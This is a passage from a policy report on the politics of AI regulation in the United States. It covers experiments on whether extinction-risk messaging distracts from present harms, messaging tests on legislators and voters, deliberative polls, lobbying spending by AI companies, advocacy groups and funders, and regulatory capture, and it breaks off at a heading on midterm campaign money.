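Critics besides Gebru and Bender also think warnings about extinction distract from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that attention is limited, so time and money spent on a speculative disaster can't go to helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a job. They add that such talk attracts investment and gives technology executives more influence over policy.

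*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and finds each step doubtful. Such talk may not have caused the investment boom, for example, because the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. Even if it did, more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a distraction, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent. It also points out that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind, so they don't look like a plan to shift attention to extinction.

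Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument that concerns individual readers. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

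The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
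|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3,000 people) | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 2 (3,000 people) | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 3 (4,800 people) | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |
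| 3 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |

The intervals are rough calculations from the published effects and unadjusted p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5 percent threshold.

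Only one row supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, but the result just missed significance after the adjustment. The third, larger study didn't reproduce this result. Its intervals on the ten-point scales rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points, so reading about extinction probably distracts individual readers only slightly, if at all. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

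This does not settle the dispute, because respondents could raise both ratings without lowering either, while an editor with one front page or a committee chair with two hearing days has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In newsrooms, any distraction is limited, since content analyses find that existential risk gets only a small share of AI coverage. Legislatures are harder to assess, because a state senator who spends a session on a frontier AI bill may have no time left for one on hiring software, and surveys of newspaper readers could not detect that.

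Even for individuals, a forced trade-off would be a better test than ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a randomised trial scheduled to run from August to November 2026, has participants divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The trial is about how people's sense of identity affects their priorities, but the same method would suit the distraction dispute well, because giving more to one cause leaves less for the others.

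### Emails to state legislators

Experiments on lawmakers are much rarer than experiments on the public. Schiff and Schiff ran the best-known one on AI, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, practically all of them. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls and only described the think tank. Each pair had one email about technological competition and one about ethics.

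Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Every email also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

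Emails with expert information drew 28 percent more engagement than the control emails, and emails with stories drew 34 percent more. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because policy circles put so much weight on technical expertise. Among both parties, emphasizing ethics worked as well as emphasizing competition. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy were more responsive, as were those in full-time, well-staffed legislatures.

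A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may have clicked without mentioning it to the legislator, and an opponent of regulation has as much reason to read about AI as a supporter. A vote also depends on party leaders, donors, constituents and the wording of the bill, none of which an email changes. The experiment shows how to get a busy office to look at a subject. That matters most when few lawmakers have thought about the subject, as in 2021, but by 2026 most had heard plenty about AI. None of the six emails was about catastrophic risk, so the results don't show whether warnings of extinction would have helped or hurt.

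### Speeches about jobs and the economy

The largest recent test of political messages about AI uses a more mainstream worry, the effect on jobs and working conditions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024, including 3,979 Americans. A control group read nothing, and three other groups each read a different statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read a politician's statement.

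| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points (−5.0 to −0.2) | −3.0 points (−5.5 to −0.5) |
| Balanced | +4.0 points (1.6 to 6.4) | −3.5 points (−5.9 to −1.1) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points (4.3 to 9.1) | No significant change |

The figures compare each group with the control group, in which 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The intervals are again estimated from the published p-values. The p-value for the pessimistic statement is given only as below 0.001, so its interval is calculated as if the result were as precise as the others.

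The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, and suggest this is one reason parties had avoided the subject. Their conclusion fits the optimistic and balanced statements better than the pessimistic one, which is closest to what supporters of tighter rules say. They also reached it before the 2026 midterms, when candidates did campaign on AI.

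The statements mainly affected people who had held the opposite view. The optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about jobs, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology and were similar in the United States, Germany and Italy.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and support this with a message test on 1,063 people. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public more engaged with AI governance, so the test is advocacy research. They may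 well be right about what worries people. But in the larger experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a statement about jobs raised concern without making people more willing to sign, so greater worry isn't enough to show that a message will mobilise people.

Supporters of lighter rules also have messages that persuade the public, at least when no one rebuts them. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. People who read that AI was good for the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

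### China, party and the messenger

Opponents of strict rules often argue that regulation would let China win. The clearest experiment on this was for a 2019 report by the research centre GovAI, which tested several short messages about an arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of them barely changed people's preferences, but a warning about the dangers of such a race produced a 27 percent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Americans had heard far less about Chinese AI then, so a repeat might give a different result.

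CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more recent but less conclusive. In this University of Maryland survey, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. Measuring how much the argument reduced support would require an experiment in which some people never hear it.

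Party cues might matter more than arguments, because people with weak opinions often adopt those of politicians they trust. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which found that North Americans' beliefs about the economic effects of AI tend to follow existing political divides. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit this tendency. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, cited by Battiston and colleagues, offers evidence against this, since promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Neither result shows what would happen if Trump or a leading Democrat endorsed a particular frontier AI bill. A simple experiment could test this by describing the same bill to everyone and randomly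 varying which politician is said to endorse it.

Most tests of whether the messenger matters come from groups with a stake in the debate, and they tend to change the message along with the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, mainly in six states. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. But the Pope's statement was that AI must be designed for the human good, which hardly anyone would reject, while Andreessen's was that AI may be one of the best things people have ever produced. The comparison therefore can't show whether voters were responding to the speaker or to the statement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better designed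 for such questions because it treats the aim of a regulation, who developed it, and whether it is national or international as separate features.

For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious had people respond to scripts by turning a dial as they listened. In the first round, they heard that catastrophic risk was worth worrying about because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full story of the Hugging Face attack came out before the second round, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

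Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so its results don't establish that incidents persuade conservatives better than executives do. By the second round, people had also had several more weeks of alarming news, which could have made almost any warning more convincing. Incidents may still be more persuasive, since an attack has actually happened, while an executive who warns about his own product invites suspicion.

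Scientists are a plausible alternative to executives as speakers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. Supporters of tighter rules would have trouble using the same approach, because AI researchers don't agree about catastrophic risk. None of these studies tested a message from a worker who had lost a job to AI, though unions would be an obvious source of such speakers.

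### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll measures what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the materials in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The method suits AI because many people answer ordinary polls about AI without knowing much about the subject. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24 percent knew that language models work by prediction.

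In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in a deliberation about AI regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says that the organisers compared participants with control groups, which is an advantage over the before-and-after survey at Harvard. But the margin of error is about 7 points for the national group and nearly 14 for the Colorado group. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. They did not discuss frontier models, so the results are more relevant to present harms than to catastrophic ones.

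The same laboratory ran a forum on AI agents for members of the public in the United States and India. The forum's partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Companies that build or use agents can learn from such a forum how people want agents to behave, but it is a less natural place to ask whether the government should stop a company from building them.

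Deliberation also reaches few voters. Even if a few hundred people change their minds after hours of discussion, legislators answer to an electorate that mostly has not had that discussion.

### How long the effects last

The most consistent finding in the randomised experiments on the public is that a single message usually moves opinion by a few points in the direction its author wants. Sometimes it hardly moves opinion at all, as in YouGov's 2023 test of arguments about a six-month pause. Most Americans already wanted rules before seeing any message, so effects this small matter less than they would if opinion were evenly divided.

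Effects on behaviour are harder to find. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent did when the survey gave them a link. The researchers calculate that 3 percent would still be 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but most Americans will never be offered a petition just after a survey has made them think about the subject. The researchers also couldn't link signatures to particular statements, so the effects they report are on what people said they would do.

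About two months later they questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a comparison is about 5 points, so half of the pessimistic statement's original effect could have remained undetected. Trump had also won the presidential election in the meantime, which gave people other things to think about.

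A real campaign repeats its message for months, and its opponents respond, so its effects could be larger or smaller than those of one page in a survey. A group with a large budget could measure them by randomly choosing which legislative districts receive its advertisements, then comparing how many voters contact their legislators and how many legislators cosponsor the bill in districts with and without the advertisements.

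## Lobbying, grants and advocacy organisations

Companies and advocacy groups try to influence AI policy year-round, and US law requires them to disclose some of what they spend. The records are good evidence of who paid for lobbying and roughly how much, but not of what they asked for.

### What the records disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies, nonprofits and lobbying firms that spend or earn more than a small amount on lobbying the federal government must file a report every quarter. Each filer lists the client, the lobbyists, the bills and issues they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted, and gives one total for its lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It doesn't have to say which side it took or how it divided the money among the issues. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*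 (2026) points out that listing an issue doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes a particular provision, and that the amount spent doesn't show that the lobbying worked.

The law treats people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client, so a chief executive who calls the president usually doesn't count. Nvidia is the best example of how much influence this definition can leave out. According to Lau and colleagues, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's quarterly lobbying totals might have been much the same if he had failed.

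Companies have other ways to gain access to the administration. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the political reform group Issue One, lists Huang, Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Oracle's Larry Ellison among the administration's appointed advisers. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that some companies hired people close to the administration, and that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money to rebuild the White House ballroom. Such pledges don't count towards a company's lobbying total.

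Nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that shows their income, spending, senior salaries and the grants they make. Public charities can remove their donors' names from the public copy. Charities can lobby only within limits, so many advocacy groups run a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can lobby without limit and keep its donors secret. With the usual extension, a group can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026, and a group that started in 2026 has until at least spring 2027 to file its first return.

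Private foundations have to name their donors and the groups they support, but a rich donor can avoid this by giving through a company or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that makes the grants in its own name. Some funders publish their grants voluntarily. Open Philanthropy has long kept a searchable, though incomplete, list of its grants, which is why journalists know more about its role than about most other donors' roles.

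### What the companies spend

Four years ago, Issue One says, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists at all. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) recorded their first small steps. In the third quarter of 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $120,000 after registering to lobby for the first time, and Anthropic spent at least $50,000. (Issue One dates Anthropic's lobbying to March 2024, perhaps because it counts only the company's own staff and not the outside firms it hired earlier.)

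| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Latest quarterly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million (third quarter of 2026) |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million (second quarter of 2026) |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.69 million (second quarter of 2026) |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million (third quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Just over $1 million | $2.11 million (third quarter of 2026) |
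| OpenAI | Under $1 million | $1.53 million (third quarter of 2026) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Over $1 million | Over $1 million (third quarter of 2025) |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the Andreessen Horowitz figure comes from TheFly's summary of that report. For 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives Google's and Microsoft's. The other three 2026 figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

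Lobbying spending is growing fastest among companies that specialise in frontier AI. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Meta still spends far more than any of them, but its quarterly total fell during 2026 from $7.1 million in the first quarter, a figure listed by the campaign group Tech Oversight.

Published totals often disagree. POGO, a government watchdog, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two used the definition in the lobbying law. That can't explain the gap, because both totals add up the same three figures. The different definitions do make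 Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, since the tax definition also covers state lobbying and some appeals to the public.

I suspect POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. A company's own total should already include those fees, so POGO would have counted them twice. The fees are about the right size to explain the difference. According to an article reproduced by Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm, Anthropic and OpenAI together paid outside firms $820,000 in the first quarter. Sources also differ on Google. Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent, Alphabet, in the second quarter, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, probably because Alphabet's subsidiaries file their own reports.

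### Why the totals overstate spending on AI safety

A company's lobbying total covers everything it lobbied on. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety online, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. Nvidia's lobbying topics included 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. OpenAI lobbied on copyright as well as safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for frontier models. Even Anthropic, whose public identity depends on safety, listed defence procurement, AI in health care, and a bill to make data centres pay for the electricity they use.

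In 2026 the companies had urgent business with the government that was largely unrelated to bills on catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline while it negotiated. A company in that position would hire lobbyists regardless of its views on regulation. By then Anthropic had already hired three new outside lobbying firms that year, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump.

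The same caution applies to national figures. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. But "AI issues" is a very broad category. In 2023 the organisations lobbying on them already included Coca-Cola, Nike, several sports leagues, record companies worried about copying, and AARP, which represents older Americans and lobbied on age discrimination in hiring.

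AI companies also lobby for subsidies and contracts. Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win an industrial policy that supports them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

No advocacy group for tighter AI rules has a lobbying staff comparable to that of the companies it faces. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since some of the companies favour more oversight, as POGO itself notes. Advocacy groups can make up some of the difference in staff with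 volunteers, press coverage and a popular cause.

### The groups that want tighter rules

These groups differ in age, money and aims at least as much as the companies do. The sizes below are approximate, and several groups have been growing quickly.

| Group | Founded | Main funders | Size | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Vitalik Buterin, earlier Elon Musk | A few dozen staff | A conditional ban on superintelligence |
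| Center for AI Safety and its action fund | 2022 and 2023 | Open Philanthropy and other donors | A few dozen staff | Safety rules for frontier developers |
| Encode | 2020 | Foundations, including Omidyar Network | Three full-time staff in 2025 | Transparency, whistleblower protection and child safety |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Individuals, some from cryptocurrency | About $7 million a year | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
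| PauseAI | 2023 | Individual donors | Mostly volunteers | A treaty to pause frontier development |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Charitable foundations | A small research staff | Limits on the power of large technology firms |
| Public Citizen | 1971 | Members and foundations | About $20 million a year for all its causes | Consumer protection and no federal override of state AI laws |
| Tech Oversight Project | 2022 | Omidyar Network and the Economic Security Project | A small campaign staff | Hearings and laws on AI, social media and data centres |
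| Institute for Family Studies | About 2009 | Conservative foundations and individuals | A think-tank staff | Protection for children, and room for states to act |
| Irreplaceable | Launched its campaign in December 2026 | Unclear | A campaign costing at least $1 million | A halt to frontier development |

The Future of Life Institute is unusually secure financially. In 2021 Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital coins that it later valued at about $665 million. The institute can therefore take positions that would put off a more cautious donor. But the gift also means that much of the campaign for a superintelligence ban depends on one person's money, which is awkward for a movement that objects to a few rich men deciding the future of AI.

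MIRI is the oldest of the groups and has changed the most. It was founded to build a safe superintelligence, then spent years researching the mathematics of controlling one. It eventually concluded that this research would not succeed in time and turned to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. PauseAI wants something similar but works through protests and local volunteers. The Center for AI Safety has stayed closer to the companies and to Washington. It does technical research, and its action fund, a 501(c)(4), lobbies for rules much less restrictive than a halt.

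Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15 to oppose a California ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions. The group later became one of the main supporters of state laws on frontier models. Its history is a small piece of evidence against the claim that work on AI's present harms has to compete with work on the risks of frontier models.

In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, subpoenaed Encode for information about its funding and communications. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called this intimidation and said that OpenAI had also asked about Encode's work on California's frontier AI law. OpenAI said it had reason to ask whether Musk was behind groups that opposed its plans to restructure. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than people had realised. Suspicions about who is behind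 a group are hard to disprove when its donors are secret, and a subpoena is expensive for a group as small as Encode, which has three employees.

The AI Now Institute, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project come mainly from the tradition of opposing corporate power. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen during his campaigns for car safety, and AI is only one of the issues it works on. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, reaches similar conclusions about technology companies. Daniel Cochrane, one of its fellows, told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Texas, Florida and Utah acted. He supports a bill by Senator Hawley that would restrict AI companions for children and make it a crime to offer a sexually explicit chatbot.

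Irreplaceable models its campaign on the 1980s movement for a nuclear freeze, according to AP. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects opposition to regulation to "break dramatically" once politicians find it untenable. Its seven-figure budget is small for a national campaign. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than $2 million on federal lobbying in one quarter.

Some business leaders also want AI regulated. After the midterms the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, asked for mandatory incident reports, rules on AI liability, and government power to stop the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. Companies that buy AI have different interests from those that sell it, and an insurer or a bank could lose a great deal from a serious accident.

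### The industry associations

The best-known associations on the other side are TechNet, which spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and NetChoice, which spent $60,000. Those sums are small because their members do most of the lobbying themselves. Companies can use an association to oppose a popular bill without doing so under their own names. NetChoice also challenges state technology laws in court, which doesn't count as lobbying.

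Chamber of Progress wants most AI rules to be federal, but its head, Adam Kovacevich, complained in the summer of 2026 that hardly anyone was working on them. He also wants more public investment so that the United States can compete with China. This position is more detailed than simple opposition to regulation, but if Congress overrode state laws without writing a federal standard, the group's members would face very few rules.

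The frontier companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to deal with governments on AI policy, but it did not plan to lobby. Such a body can share research and suggest what a reasonable safety test looks like without asking anyone to vote for a bill. If lawmakers later copy its suggestions, lobbying records may not show its influence.

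### Open Philanthropy and its fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave several hundred million dollars over about a decade to university laboratories, nonprofits and think tanks working on AI risk. In 2019 it provided the first $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which now advises many policymakers in Washington on AI. It gave about $10 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in 2023 for research that included AI and biological security.

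The most controversial grants went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for people with technical knowledge to work in government for a year or two. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI at federal departments and on congressional staffs, including those of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The main charge from critics in the article was that the fellows brought the priorities of one donor, Open Philanthropy, into the offices that write the law. Critics also said that those priorities gave more weight to distant catastrophes than to discrimination and other present harms, and that licensing, which some people in the network supported, would help the leading AI companies, to which Open Philanthropy had close ties.

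Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and later went to work there. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it doesn't tell fellows what to think or work on, and that the offices choose which fellows to take. Its defenders add that Congress pays its staff badly and has long relied on fellows paid by outside funders. Politico reported two months later that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

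The reply deals with the charge that Horizon gives orders, but a funder can have influence without giving any. The funder chooses to support fellows in AI rather than in, say, housing, and its programme attracts applicants who already share its concerns. But an office can ignore a fellow's advice. By December 2026, three years after critics said the network had taken over Washington, Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier models, so if the fellows had much power over legislation, it had very little effect. They may have had more influence on what staff knew and which experts staff called, but nobody has measured that.

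Organisations that share a funder don't always give the same advice. In December 2026 Owen Daniels of CSET suggested to AP that Democrats might align their proposals with a White House framework on child safety, electricity prices, copyright and censorship. This suggests that he isn't concerned only with extinction, though one quotation is weak evidence about CSET as a whole.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues made the most careful version of the criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied four activities that hold the AI safety community together: career advice and online forums, forecasts about AI, technical research, and competitions with cash prizes. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. An advice service steers a student towards AI safety as an important career, a forecast makes the danger look urgent, and a grant or prize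 rewards work that starts from the same assumptions. Members then take these ideas into jobs in companies, universities and government.

Shared journals, funders and career paths convincingly explain how a small group became influential so quickly. They are much less useful for judging whether the group is right, because climate science and public health have them too. A more specific worry is that the people who made the claims, paid for the research and judged its quality were often friends or colleagues. Independent replication is the usual remedy, and the AI incidents of 2026 provided some evidence from outside the group. The coalition now also includes teachers' unions and conservative churches, whose views did not come from effective altruist career advisers.

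The community's critics sometimes rely on its money without noticing. Transformer, a widely read source on the politics of AI, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, nevertheless argued in *A deal not worth making* against a bargain that would have suited many safety advocates. Leicht and Dean Ball had proposed that the advocates accept broad preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI, even if this meant leaving behind their allies on child safety and labour. Hashim thought the deal would confirm the suspicion that AI safety people were "in bed with industry" and would stop future partners from trusting them. He preferred a trade in which federal rules on frontier models would override only state laws on the same subject.

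### Do companies seek rules that burden their rivals?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. Some critics of leading AI developers similarly argue that these companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that government will impose rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

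OpenAI's record suggests that this is not the industry's usual strategy, because the company has mostly lobbied against the kind of strict rules it has endorsed in public. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later Time magazine published a document in which OpenAI urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought stricter duties. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and that May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but a company may prefer a single national rule because it expects a mild one.

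Meta's lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either. Issue One says the company worked behind the scenes to amend the Kids Online Safety Act to give the whole industry legal immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. If that is accurate, Meta wanted less liability for its competitors as well as itself. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many smaller companies, also campaigns for fewer rules, and the accusation of regulatory capture is one of its best arguments.

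The people Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed worried more about this second kind of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they spoke to 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. The experts were mainly concerned that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals too much at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels most often:

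| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Getting officials to discuss some problems and solutions rather than others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or hiring the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what outsiders can learn about the technology | 9 |
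| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much it changed policy, and 17 people can't represent the whole field. The list is still a useful correction to the lobbying records, which reliably show only the second channel. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent research funding, and better access for groups outside industry. The congressional fellows were supposed to supply that expertise, which explains why people argue so much about who pays them.

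Anthropic is the hardest case. It publicly supports binding rules for frontier developers, has given money to a nonprofit that campaigns for such rules, and lists AI safety standards among its lobbying issues. It also favours strict controls on exporting chips to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales. This position fits Stigler's theory fairly well, but it also fits the company's stated fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI. Finding out which reason counts for more would probably require internal documents.

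Amodei answered Sacks that month with a post stressing Anthropic's cooperation with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also argued that Anthropic would gain nothing by hurting start-ups, which are among its most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempts developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main duties. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but a less complete one for a company that wants to train its own frontier model and would reach the revenue threshold with a much smaller legal staff than Anthropic's.

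AI companies could also have either sincere or selfish motives for seeking antitrust protection. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied for such protection so that competitors could share information, which is consistent with what Altman and Amodei were saying about safety. But companies that may legally agree to slow down could also agree to spend less on research or keep their prices up. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting only exchanges about safety and letting an outside body attend them.

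Amodei's proposed waiting periods would probably protect Anthropic less than critics suspect, because they would slow the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. Licensed tests and permanent outside evaluators are more likely to favour large companies, because much of their cost is the same for developers of any size. Funding everyone's evaluations through a fee that rises with revenue would remove most of that advantage. If a company supported the evaluations but opposed the fee, its critics would have much better evidence of regulatory capture than they have now.

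## Campaign money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Many of the people and companies that lobby on AI also paid for campaign advertisements in 2026. Super PACs must report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) as independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without coordination with any campaign. The reports are more informative than lobbying records because each lists the candidate, whether the spending was for or against them, and the amount. They don't show whether an advertisement changed any votes.

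### Who paid for the campaigns

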